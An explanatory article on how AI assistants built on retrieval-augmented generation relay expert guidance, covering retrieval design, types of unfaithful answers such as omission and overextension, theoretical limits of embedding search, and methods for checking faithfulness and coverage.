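# How faithfully AI assistants relay an authoritative body of guidance

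## What it means to be faithful to a source

Many organisations that publish expert guidance now offer an AI assistant to relay it. The operator picks a fixed set of authoritative documents, called the source corpus, and instructs a language model to answer only from them. Members of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) can question an assistant that answers only from the society's cancer guidelines, as ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, explained in The ASCO Post's *How the AI-Powered ASCO® Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making*. In Britain, the public can use GOV.UK Chat to ask questions about some 80,000 pages of government guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Lawyers can use Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches a library written by more than 650 attorney editors, as Magesh,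 Surani and colleagues describe in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

An answer is faithful to its source if the two agree, whether or not the source is right. AI assistants save people a great deal of reading, but they rewrite the guidance to fit the question, and the rewritten version can differ from the original in ways that matter to the person asking.

### From question to answer

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the corpus for passages relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built such a system for the guidelines of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and described each step in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*.

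The team first selected 300 clinical guidelines from the 2,164 documents NICE supplied. It left out, among other documents, the appraisals in which NICE judges whether new medicines are worth their cost. So NICE may have a clear position on a new drug that this system cannot find, however well the later steps work.

The 300 guidelines average 9,611 words each. The team's software divided them at their headings, split any passage longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and merged those shorter than 200 with their neighbours, which produced 10,195 passages. Where it split a long passage, it repeated 50 tokens on both sides of the cut. A rule and its exception can still land in different passages, and the search may then return one without the other.

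Next, an embedding model turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in one of the models the team tested). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model turns the user's question into a vector, and the software scores every passage against it with the dot product:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i$$

Here *A* is the question's vector, *B* is the passage's vector, and *n* is the number of entries in each. Because every vector has length one, the score is the cosine of the angle between *A* and *B*. It is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing in common.

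Lewis and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a question about clot-dissolving treatment through a catheter for a patient who has a deep vein thrombosis and has had symptoms for a month. A passage on that treatment scores 0.95, and a passage on hormone replacement therapy scores 0.15. The higher-scoring passage is the right one to retrieve, but it covers patients whose symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, so it does not cover this patient. The score measures how closely the subjects match, which leaves the language model to determine whether the rule applies.

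A search by meaning can miss rare medical terms, so the team also ran a keyword search. Each search scored a passage by dividing a weight by the sum of a constant and the passage's rank, and the team merged the results by adding the two scores. A slower model then compared the question directly with each leading candidate and reordered them. The top ten passages went into the prompt with the question and a set of rules. The model was to use only the supplied text, and to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" if none of it was relevant. That reply is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer all or part of a question because the source does not settle it.

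The model then writes its answer. Magesh and colleagues compare answering from retrieved text to an open-book exam, but warn that a model may follow its training data instead. The prompt contains rules against this, but nothing in the system forces the model to follow them.

Faithfulness also applies to citations. In ASCO's assistant, clicking a reference opens the guideline with the supporting sentence highlighted. This lets a reader check that the sentence supports the answer, but not that the model used it to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not relied on the document it cited. It had produced the statement from training and attached a document that matched. The paper uses "citation faithfulness" to mean that the model relied on the cited document to arrive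 at its statement, so a citation can lack faithfulness even when the statement agrees perfectly with the source.

Some current models can take in a million tokens at once, so an operator could skip the search and put the whole document in the prompt. No exception would then be lost where the document is split, but the extra text can make answers worse. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, gave seven Gemini models either a full reference article on a condition or a condensed version of its relevant section. Every model did better with the condensed section. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute this to the full article's many branches for other patient groups and degrees of severity, which compete with the branch that applies. *FinSAgent* (2026) reports a similar result outside medicine. A model with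 a company's entire annual filing in its prompt answered 44.8% of 143 questions fully correctly and scored below systems that planned their searches.

By contrast, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 answered every simple one-step question correctly at lengths of 800,000 to a million tokens, with 16 cases at each length. These results are compatible because finding one stated fact in a long text is easier than picking the rule that fits a particular patient from a page of rules for many kinds of patient, and applying guidance usually involves the harder task.

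### One recommendation, three faulty answers

The following recommendation is invented, and so is the drug:

> Consider tesmarol for adults with sciatica, unless they have kidney disease. Stop treatment after 6 weeks.

The recommendation has a population (adults with sciatica), a hedge ("consider", which is weaker than "offer" in this invented guideline), an exception (kidney disease) and a time limit (6 weeks).

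**Distortion** occurs when an answer changes the meaning, scope or certainty of something the source addresses. For example, if the source presents tesmarol as an option, an assistant distorts it by answering, "Adults with sciatica should take tesmarol for up to 6 weeks, unless they have kidney disease," because "should" turns the option into an instruction.

Now suppose the assistant answers, "Doctors can consider tesmarol for adults with sciatica, for up to 6 weeks." This is **omission**, where the answer leaves out something in the source that the reader needed. Each part of the sentence matches the recommendation, but a reader with kidney disease doesn't get the warning.

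A third answer is: "Doctors can consider tesmarol for adults and teenagers with sciatica, for up to 6 weeks, unless they have kidney disease." This is **overextension**, applying the source to a case it does not cover or adding a claim it does not contain. The text does not show whether the experts behind the recommendation had no trials in teenagers or had some and disliked the results, so an assistant asked about a 15-year-old should abstain on that point. Answering "consider this treatment" to the thrombosis question would be the same error, because it would apply a 14-day rule to a patient who has had symptoms for a month.

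Distortion, overextension and omission can be hard to tell apart. Leaving out the kidney exception makes the recommendation seem broader than it is, and a strict reader might call that a distortion of scope. It helps to check an answer one claim, or single checkable statement, at a time. A claim that misstates the source is a distortion, and one that goes beyond it is an overextension. If every claim holds up but the reader still lacks something they needed, the fault is omission. Omission therefore depends on who is asking, because someone who has already told the assistant that their kidneys are healthy loses little when it leaves out the exception.

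In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark every stretch of a one-sentence news summary that the article did not support. They called an error "intrinsic" if it misused material from the article, as when a summary turned a mayoral candidate into a former mayor, and "extrinsic" if it brought in material from elsewhere. Intrinsic errors are close to distortion and extrinsic ones to overextension. Their scheme has no category for omission, because annotators could mark only words that were in the summary. The faithfulness score that Lewis and colleagues used also misses omissions. It would give full marks to the tesmarol answer without its kidney exception, because it measures whether the claims in an answer follow from the retrieved passages.

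### True, faithful and complete

A statement can be true and still unfaithful to its source. One summary in the study by Maynez and colleagues correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article it summarized did not mention the year. Such cases were rare, as more than 90% of the extrinsic additions (information not found in the article) were wrong.

An answer that an assistant draws from a corpus can have four distinct properties. It is *true* if it matches the facts. It is *faithful to the retrieved passages* if those passages support everything in it. It is *faithful to the whole corpus* if the corpus supports everything in it, with newer pages overriding older ones. It is *complete* if it contains everything in the corpus that the reader needed.

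Any one of these can occur without the other three. Suppose a reader asks how to take tesmarol for sciatica. An old edition of the guideline allowed 12 weeks of use, and its page is still in the search index. The current edition cut the limit to 6 weeks because longer use damages the kidneys. Another current page gives a dose of 20 mg a day, which a recent trial has shown to be too high.

| Answer | The one property it has | Why it lacks the others |
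|---|---|---|
| "Sciatica often gets better without treatment." | True | The model drew on its training. No page in the corpus contains the statement, and the reader learns nothing about taking tesmarol. |
| "Adults can safely take tesmarol for up to 12 weeks." | Faithful to the retrieved passages | The search returned only the old page. The current limit is 6 weeks, longer use does harm, and the kidney exception is missing. |
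| "The right dose is 20 mg a day." | Faithful to the whole corpus | The search missed the dose page, and the model supplied the figure from training. The trial has overtaken it, and the exception and time limit are missing. |
| "Doctors can consider tesmarol for adults with sciatica, at 20 mg a day for up to 6 weeks, unless they have kidney disease. It also prevents migraine." | Complete | The last sentence is false, and no page supports it. |

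A model that sticks closely to its source will repeat the source's errors, which is a practical worry when the source is out of date. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 patient scenarios around recent changes in clinical guidance. With no guideline in the prompt, the models followed the new guidance 70.9% of the time on average. Adding the current edition raised that by 15 percentage points. Adding the superseded edition lowered every model's score below what it had been with no guideline.

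A valid legal source can contain outdated law. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, that relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a real case that had not been overruled, but that case only described *Casey*, and the tool relayed the description as current law.

An assistant can relay a current guideline faithfully and still give an answer that is wrong for a particular case. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, gives an example from OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians. The patient was in a prescribing cascade, where doctors treat one drug's side effect with another drug. OpenEvidence followed the guideline but did not identify the cascade, and it recommended raising the dose of furosemide, a diuretic, when the dose should have been lowered.

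Evaluators distinguish these properties differently, which makes their headline figures hard to compare. The Government Digital Service, which builds GOV.UK Chat, separates three of them in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026): whether an answer follows the retrieved content, whether its facts check out against GOV.UK, and whether it includes all necessary details. The service's overall accuracy score combines them. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), also from the service, reports that answers the assessors marked inaccurate had often covered only part of the question. Magesh and colleagues count such partial answers as correct. But they call an answer "misgrounded" if it cites a case from the wrong jurisdiction, even when the search returned that case and the answer would pass a computer scientist's check against the retrieved text.

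### Why the issuer's name raises the stakes

A claim about tesmarol on an unknown website has only the website's reputation behind it, but readers credit the same claim with a medical society's standing when it comes from the society's own assistant.

In the Government Digital Service's first pilot of GOV.UK Chat, some users dismissed the risk of error because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). Some participants in later research thought the answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. The crown logo also signalled to users that the tool was trustworthy. After the team rewrote its warnings, just under 80% of participants understood that an answer might be wrong, but about one in five still did not (*How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024).

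Those users had a sensible starting point, since officials wrote the pages and most of what they say is reliable. But an answer is as reliable as the pages only if it is faithful to them and complete, and the crown logo is not evidence of either.

Source links help readers who open them, but may give other readers confidence in an answer they haven't checked. The Government Digital Service found that users took the linked pages as a marker of credibility. Omissions are the hardest faults to catch by following links, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. To notice a missing exception, a reader has to go through the guidance itself, which is the work the assistant is meant to save them.

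An unfaithful answer can also hurt the issuer. A patient who reads "adults with sciatica should take tesmarol" under a medical society's name has received advice that the society's experts never gave, even if the society says its assistant isn't meant to give advice. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to give advice, and Hudis told The ASCO Post that ASCO's assistant is not a clinical support tool.

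## What theory says about where guidance gets lost

A condition in a guideline reaches the reader only if the search finds it, the model uses it, and the wording of the answer preserves it. Theory offers four reasons why conditions go missing. Small losses compound from step to step, a search that stores one vector per passage cannot return every combination of passages, common tests reward models for guessing, and a model has nothing to read where a sentence is missing.

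### Small losses multiply

Take the kidney exception in the tesmarol recommendation, and suppose the search finds it with probability 0.9. Once the search has found it, the model uses it with probability 0.9, and once the model has used it, the wording is correct with probability 0.95. With these illustrative figures, the exception survives with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.77$$

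If such conditions survive independently, a reader who needs three of them has a 0.77³, or about 46%, chance of getting all three. With five conditions, the chance is 27%. A system can therefore do well at each step and still give incomplete answers more often than not.

Conditions in a guideline are often not independent. If all three sit in one passage, the search finds all of them or none, and the chance of a complete answer rises to 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.95)³, about 56%. If they survived or failed together at every step, it would be 77%. If instead no answer lost more than one condition, only 31% of answers would be complete. An average of 2.3 of the three conditions survive in all these cases, so dependence affects only whether the losses are concentrated in a few answers or spread across many.

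The steps can also affect one another. According to *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), models often misuse retrieved passages because the search returned irrelevant text along with the useful text. An operator who tests the model on hand-picked passages, then multiplies the result by the search's success rate, will probably overestimate how well the whole system performs.

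A model can follow its passages closely even when the search has found the wrong ones, so a good score at one step doesn't guarantee a good score at another. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested 167 configurations. Among the tuned set-ups, the one with the weakest search used the same search settings as the one with the highest average faithfulness score, 0.98 out of 1.

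The multiplication leaves out the possibility that a model might use its training to supply a condition lost at an earlier step. *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a "lucky guess" and includes it as a separate term in its formula for failure. Without that term, the product understates how often well-known conditions survive. It also counts every condition equally, although a reader with kidney disease would suffer more from losing the exception than from losing the time limit. Finding the weakest step in a real system requires measurement, because the multiplication cannot identify it.

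### What a search with one vector per passage can return

A complete answer may need a rule from one page, an exception from another and a definition from a third. An embedding-based search returns those three passages together only if the question's vector scores them above all the others. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that when vectors have too few dimensions (entries in each vector), no question vector can do this for some combinations of passages.

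The theorem concerns a corpus of *n* passages in which every set of *k* passages should be retrievable. For each set, the lowest score inside it must exceed the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Any two different sets each contain a passage that the other lacks. Each set's question vector must score its own passage at least 2γ above the other set's passage, so the two question vectors must lie at least 2γ apart.

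Now draw a ball of radius γ around each question vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, volume grows with the *d*th power of the radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* balls. Each set needs its own ball, which gives

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

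With 10,000 passages, sets of ten and a gap of 0.2, the minimum is 33 dimensions. The NICE system described earlier had about that many passages and returned ten at a time, but one of its models used 2,048 dimensions, so the theorem is no obstacle to a system of that size.

The true requirement is higher than this minimum. Weller and colleagues removed the text and let a computer place the vectors wherever they worked best. Returning every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4. They estimated by extrapolation that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough for all pairs at about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions at about 250 million.

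Later work shows that the answer depends heavily on how large the gap must be. Wang, Yin and colleagues proved in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that if any gap will do, the necessary dimension grows with *k* but not with the size of the corpus. When the gap is tiny, however, a slight change to a document can reverse the ranking. Wang and colleagues also found that in a large corpus the gap cannot exceed roughly 1/√*k*, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible in any number of dimensions once the sets exceed about 25 passages.

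Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a dimension proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is necessary and sufficient for a gap close to the best possible. The logarithm grows slowly, which helps explain why vectors of about a thousand entries can serve very large collections.

#### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a test set called LIMIT to see whether real embedding models have trouble with simple questions. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each question. The right answers all come from a pool of 46 documents, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair.

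The single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives 19% for a model called Promptriever and about 10% for Google's Gemini Embeddings. Weller and colleagues tried a version of the test with only the 46 relevant documents, and no single-vector model solved that version even when allowed to return 20 of the documents.

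A shortage of dimensions cannot explain that second failure. The models had at least 1,024 dimensions, and 12 were enough for the 46 documents when the computer placed the vectors freely. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, offer a better explanation. They kept the document vectors from two embedding models fixed and calculated a well-placed vector for each question. Those vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all of 20 datasets, while the models' own question vectors rarely retrieved more than 50%.

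So a suitable question vector usually exists, but the model doesn't learn to produce it. After training on some of the LIMIT questions, one model answered those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new questions. Wikum and colleagues say their training method explains part of the gap, and a better method might narrow it.

Three kinds of search avoid the bound. Keyword search in effect gives each document a very long vector with an entry for every word, and BM25, a standard keyword method, got an almost perfect score on LIMIT. But keyword search depends on matching words. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, a single-vector model, fell by 38.9%.

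Multi-vector search stores several vectors per document, typically one for each token, and matches them to the words of the question. One such model beat the single-vector models on LIMIT but did not solve it. After training in the study by Wikum and colleagues, a multi-vector model found 99.8% of the right documents for new questions. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that for some collections, single-vector search needs vectors of exponential size, while multi-vector search needs only polynomial size.

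A model can also read the question and the documents together. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions this way when Weller and colleagues gave it the 46 documents. Reading a whole corpus for each question is too slow, so operators usually apply this method to a shortlist. It cannot recover a passage that the earlier search left off that list. The single-vector bound is less of a concern for the NICE system, which did not rely on vector search alone.

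The theorem shows that some combinations of passages cannot be retrieved when the dimension is too low, but it does not identify which ones. Answering real questions requires only a small fraction of all combinations, and the proof does not imply that a rule and its exception are among those that cannot be retrieved.

### Why models guess when the source is silent

Even a perfect search returns nothing useful when the guidance doesn't cover a question. The assistant should then decline to answer, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

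Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

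They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points:

| Confidence in the answer | Expected score, right-or-wrong marking | Expected score, 9-point penalty | Better choice under the penalty |
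|---|---:|---:|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.00 | Abstain |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 | Abstain |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 | Either |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | Answer |

Adding a search does not remove the problem because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search fails to produce a confident answer.

For an assistant that relays guidance, the scoring rule also needs to count an answer as right only when the source supports it, and to apply the threshold to the model's confidence in that support. Otherwise, a model that is 95% confident from its training that tesmarol works in teenagers would score better on average by answering, even with the 9-point penalty and a guideline that covers only adults. That answer would overextend the guideline even if it were true.

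The argument assumes that training pushes models towards whatever the tests reward. It proves which answer scores best, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from the scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this objection. Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for not abstaining as causes, but don't separate the two by experiment.

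*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the explanation more broadly. It argues that the scoring account assumes a model can represent facts and detect when it lacks them, and that hallucination comes from the architecture, which better incentives would not change. This is a fair challenge to the idea that new scoring would be enough, but a weaker one to the claim that current scoring makes hallucination worse. OpenAI's post about the scoring paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, says only that hallucinations persist "partly" because of evaluation methods.

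Much of this dispute depends on whether models can detect when they are likely to be wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that the confidence models state does not reliably distinguish their correct answers from their hallucinated ones. For one DeepSeek configuration, average confidence was nearly identical for both. Such a model could not follow the 90% rule well, even with a strong incentive to do so.

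Training can improve this ability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewarded a model under varying penalties for error, and its stated confidence then tracked its accuracy much more closely. Training a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt has proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which the model did not learn to change its behaviour with the threshold, and presents a method meant to fix this. These results favour the scoring account over the claim that architecture rules out any improvement, although they come from general questions, not from questions that a body of guidance leaves unanswered.

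### Why a gap is hard to notice

An assistant could recover from a failed search by noticing that an exception was missing and searching again. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason why omissions are hard to notice. Nearly all current language models use a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, the model compares a vector with the "key" vectors of the tokens available to it, and draws most information from the tokens whose keys match best. A missing sentence has no tokens, so it has no keys for attention to match.

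Fu and colleagues gave models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* and asked the model to find them, it scored about 99.5%. Marking each deletion with the words "missing line" raised the score on deletions to 87.4%.

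Both comparisons fit the hypothesis, but neither isolates attention as the cause. Lines from *Harry Potter* are also easier to find in a poem because their subject is different. The marker gives attention something to match, but it also shows the model where to look. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The test covers only deleted lines, and the model has the original for comparison.

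A model can learn to register the absence of a specific word, so the strong version of the argument, that attention cannot represent absence at all, is wrong. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports features inside a model that switch off when a particular word appears. In one example, the word "twitter" draws attention away from another word and suppresses the feature, so when the feature is active, it implicitly encodes that "twitter" is absent. Detecting that a guideline lacks an exception it ought to contain is harder, because that first requires some expectation of what the guideline should say.

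The argument also doesn't explain every omission. If the search returned the kidney exception and the model left it out, the exception was already in the text the model could attend to. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) offers a different explanation for such cases. Models given a narrow task left out safety-critical details that they could report when asked an open question, which suggests that the task shaped what they mentioned. An assistant asked only for the length of a tesmarol course might omit the kidney exception for the same reason.

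The attention argument applies more directly to a model that checks another model's answer. The checker can compare an invented dose with the source, but a missing exception leaves no phrase in the answer to examine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the marker Fu and colleagues used cannot help here, because anyone who could place it would already know what was missing. A list of required claims can help by giving the checker specific words to look for in the answer, such as "not for people with kidney disease", but someone must first have put that exception on the list.

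## How fidelity is checked at scale

A person can check an answer by comparing it with the guidance, but this is slow and expensive. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), hiring freelancers to check short biographies written by language models cost about $4 per biography. Operators therefore leave most of the checking to software, often a language model, called a judge, that grades another model's answers.

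The two main methods are claim checking and coverage checking. Claim checking looks for each of the answer's statements in the source, which can catch distortion and overextension. Coverage checking looks in the answer for each required item from the source, which can catch omission.

### Claim checking

The software splits an answer into claims, matches each claim to source text, and labels it supported, contradicted or absent. It then reports

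$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

A claim that contradicts the guidance is usually a distortion, and one that doesn't appear in it is usually an overextension. Many tools merge the two labels into "not supported", so the operator has to work out which fault occurred.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test behind the labels, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* passes if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the part of the corpus that the system supplied as evidence. The reader has to interpret the statement in context. For example, a reader can check "He was 25 years old" only if the conversation shows that it means George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out.

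FActScore turned these single judgements into a percentage. Min and colleagues broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They calculated the share of each biography's facts that Wikipedia supported, then averaged the shares. They also built an automatic version that searches Wikipedia for each fact and has a language model judge whether the fact is supported.

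Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their score: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, but guidance often doesn't. Reviewers may disagree over whether "can take" fairly conveys "consider". The kidney exception matters more than most other details about tesmarol. The corpus may contain both an old edition and the new one. The score also ignores questions the model declined to answer, so an assistant that answers only easy questions looks better than one that attempts them all.

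*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to retrieval-augmented generation. In response to one prompt, a language model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. In response to a second, it judges whether the retrieved passages support each statement, giving a brief explanation before each yes or no. Ragas needs no reference answer or second search, so an operator can run it on any question, including one a user has just asked.

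#### Splitting the answer

Splitting a sentence badly can produce a wrong verdict. "Adults with healthy kidneys can take tesmarol" agrees with the guideline, but an extractor might shorten it to "Adults can take tesmarol", which a strict checker would reject. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles who supports government regulation. If the extracted claim is only that he supports regulation, a checker may find that he opposes it in other industries and call the claim false.

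The claim extractor, Claimify, first removes anything in a sentence that can't be checked. It then uses the question and nearby sentences to resolve ambiguous wording, and splits the sentence into claims, adding any implied context in square brackets. If it cannot resolve an ambiguity, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.

Discarding sentences is a particular risk with guidance, because much of it consists of instructions. Factcheck-GPT, one of the methods Metropolitansky and Larson compared with Claimify, classes imperative sentences as non-claims. A tool that drops non-claims would not check "Stop treatment after 12 weeks", even if the guideline's limit were 6. SAFE, which extended FActScore beyond biographies, filters out claims it labels irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites criticism that this step also removes many checkable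 claims.

A language model may also correct an error while extracting claims from an answer, and the checker would then approve a statement the assistant never made. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has its extractor copy claims exactly as written, even if they look wrong. The extractor takes at most ten claims per answer, so the checker can miss later errors in a long answer.

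#### Verifying the claims

A general-purpose model can label the claims, but small models trained for the task are cheaper to run. MiniCheck is a family of such verifiers. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a smaller one, with a billion parameters, to write a short rationale before its yes or no. A version trained without the rationale did much worse, with a balanced accuracy of 57.5% instead of 78.1%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%.)

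Verifiers can also be specialised. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained MiniCheck on financial claims, and the retrained version beat the original on the paper's own test and on two outside finance tests. A general verifier may therefore need similar retraining before an operator uses it on medical or legal guidance.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) notes that MiniCheck does not take a question as input. This can hide overextension. In the earlier example, the patient has had a deep vein thrombosis for a month, but the guideline covers only the first 14 days. If the assistant answers "Consider catheter treatment", a verifier that receives only this claim and the passage may label it supported. Claimify's brackets could help, because "Consider catheter treatment [for a patient with a month of symptoms]" clearly goes beyond the 14-day rule.

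### Coverage checking

Coverage checking starts with a list of the items that a complete answer needs. A judge then looks for each item in the answer and reports

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{required items found in the answer}}{\text{all required items}}$$

Researchers often call the items "nuggets". *CoverageBench* (2026) traces the method to the question-answering track of TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems. Each question in that track came with a set of facts a correct answer should contain. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes a version that stores each item as a question with a known answer, such as "Who should not take tesmarol?", and counts how many the text answers correctly.

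Suppose a reader asks how to use tesmarol for sciatica, and the assistant replies: "Tesmarol is an option for adults with sciatica. The dose is 20 mg a day. It also prevents migraine." The corpus contains the recommendation and a separate page with the dose. Together they give six required items:

| Statement | In the answer | Required by the guidance |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Tesmarol is an option, not an instruction | Yes | Yes |
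| It is for adults | Yes | Yes |
| It is for sciatica | Yes | Yes |
| The dose is 20 mg a day | Yes | Yes |
| It is not for people with kidney disease | No | Yes |
| Treatment stops after 6 weeks | No | Yes |
| It prevents migraine | Yes | No |

The guidance supports four of the answer's five claims, so support is 80%. The answer contains four of the six required items, so coverage is 67%. Deleting the migraine sentence would raise support to 100% and leave coverage unchanged, and the reader would still not know about the kidney exception or the time limit.

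These percentages depend on how finely the software splits the text. If it kept the first sentence as a single claim, the answer would have three claims, two of them supported, and support would fall from 80% to 67%. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point, since a claim that California banned plastic bags also implies that California exists. Scores from two tools are therefore comparable only if both split answers the same way.

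Weighting every item equally is another weakness. The pyramid method, developed for summaries, gives an item more weight if more human-written summaries include it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calculates precision and recall together and weights recall by the importance of each fact. If experts gave the kidney exception a weight of 3 and the other items 1 each, the tesmarol answer would cover 4 points out of 8, or 50%. For a dangerous omission, an operator may prefer to fail any answer without the warning, whatever its percentage.

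The result is only as good as the list, and a fixed list cannot account for what a reader has already told the assistant.

Ragas has a measure called "answer relevance", which is meant to penalise incomplete answers without needing a list of required items. A model infers the question from the answer, and the software compares the inferred question with the real one. This can reveal an answer that ignores half of a question. But removing the kidney exception from an answer about tesmarol would hardly change the inferred question, so the measure is a poor substitute for a list.

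### Whole-answer judges, marked spans and citations

A judge can also grade an answer as a whole, given the question, the source, the answer and a description of the quality to grade. Es and colleagues tried this as a baseline by asking ChatGPT for a faithfulness score from 0 to 10. On pairs of answers to 50 questions, the score agreed with human annotators 72% of the time, compared with 95% for the claim-based method. The two answers in each pair were fairly easy to tell apart, because ChatGPT had written one with the source page and the other without it.

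A mark of 8 out of 10 could mean a clumsy phrase or a missing contraindication, so it does little to help the operator fix the fault. But a whole-answer judge can notice problems of emphasis that claim checking misses. An answer might spend three sentences on a drug's benefits and mention the exception in its last few words. A hurried reader could miss the exception even though every claim is supported and every item is present.

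A judge can use a scale with more levels than supported and unsupported. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses five: supported, amplified (the answer drops a critical qualifier), contradicted, misattributed and fabricated. The failure rate depends on which levels count as failures. The paper counts only the last two, so an answer that drops a qualifier does not raise its failure rate. To detect small changes in certainty, a judge can instead compare the source sentence with the answer and pick the one that sounds more certain.

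**Span marking** highlights the words in an answer that the source does not support. LettuceDetect, a tool that Kovács and Recski (2025) trained on answers annotated by people, uses the retrieved passages and the question to estimate the probability that each token in the answer is unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span. In one annotated example, the passage describes the third quartile as splitting off the lowest 75% of values, or the highest 25%. A model wrote "highest 75%", and the annotators marked that phrase. LettuceDetect can process 30 to 60 examples a second on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to check live answers.

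In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a later detector that also labels each span it flags as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or a fabricated reference. None of the three labels covers omission. Half of their new examples are correct answers. They made the other half by changing small pieces of correct answers, so they knew exactly which characters were wrong.

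*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internal representations to find tokens on which the retrieved documents had little influence, on the theory that these are more likely to be unsupported. Operators who reach a model only through a provider's interface usually can't see those representations. A passage can also strongly influence a sentence that misstates it, so influence doesn't guarantee agreement.

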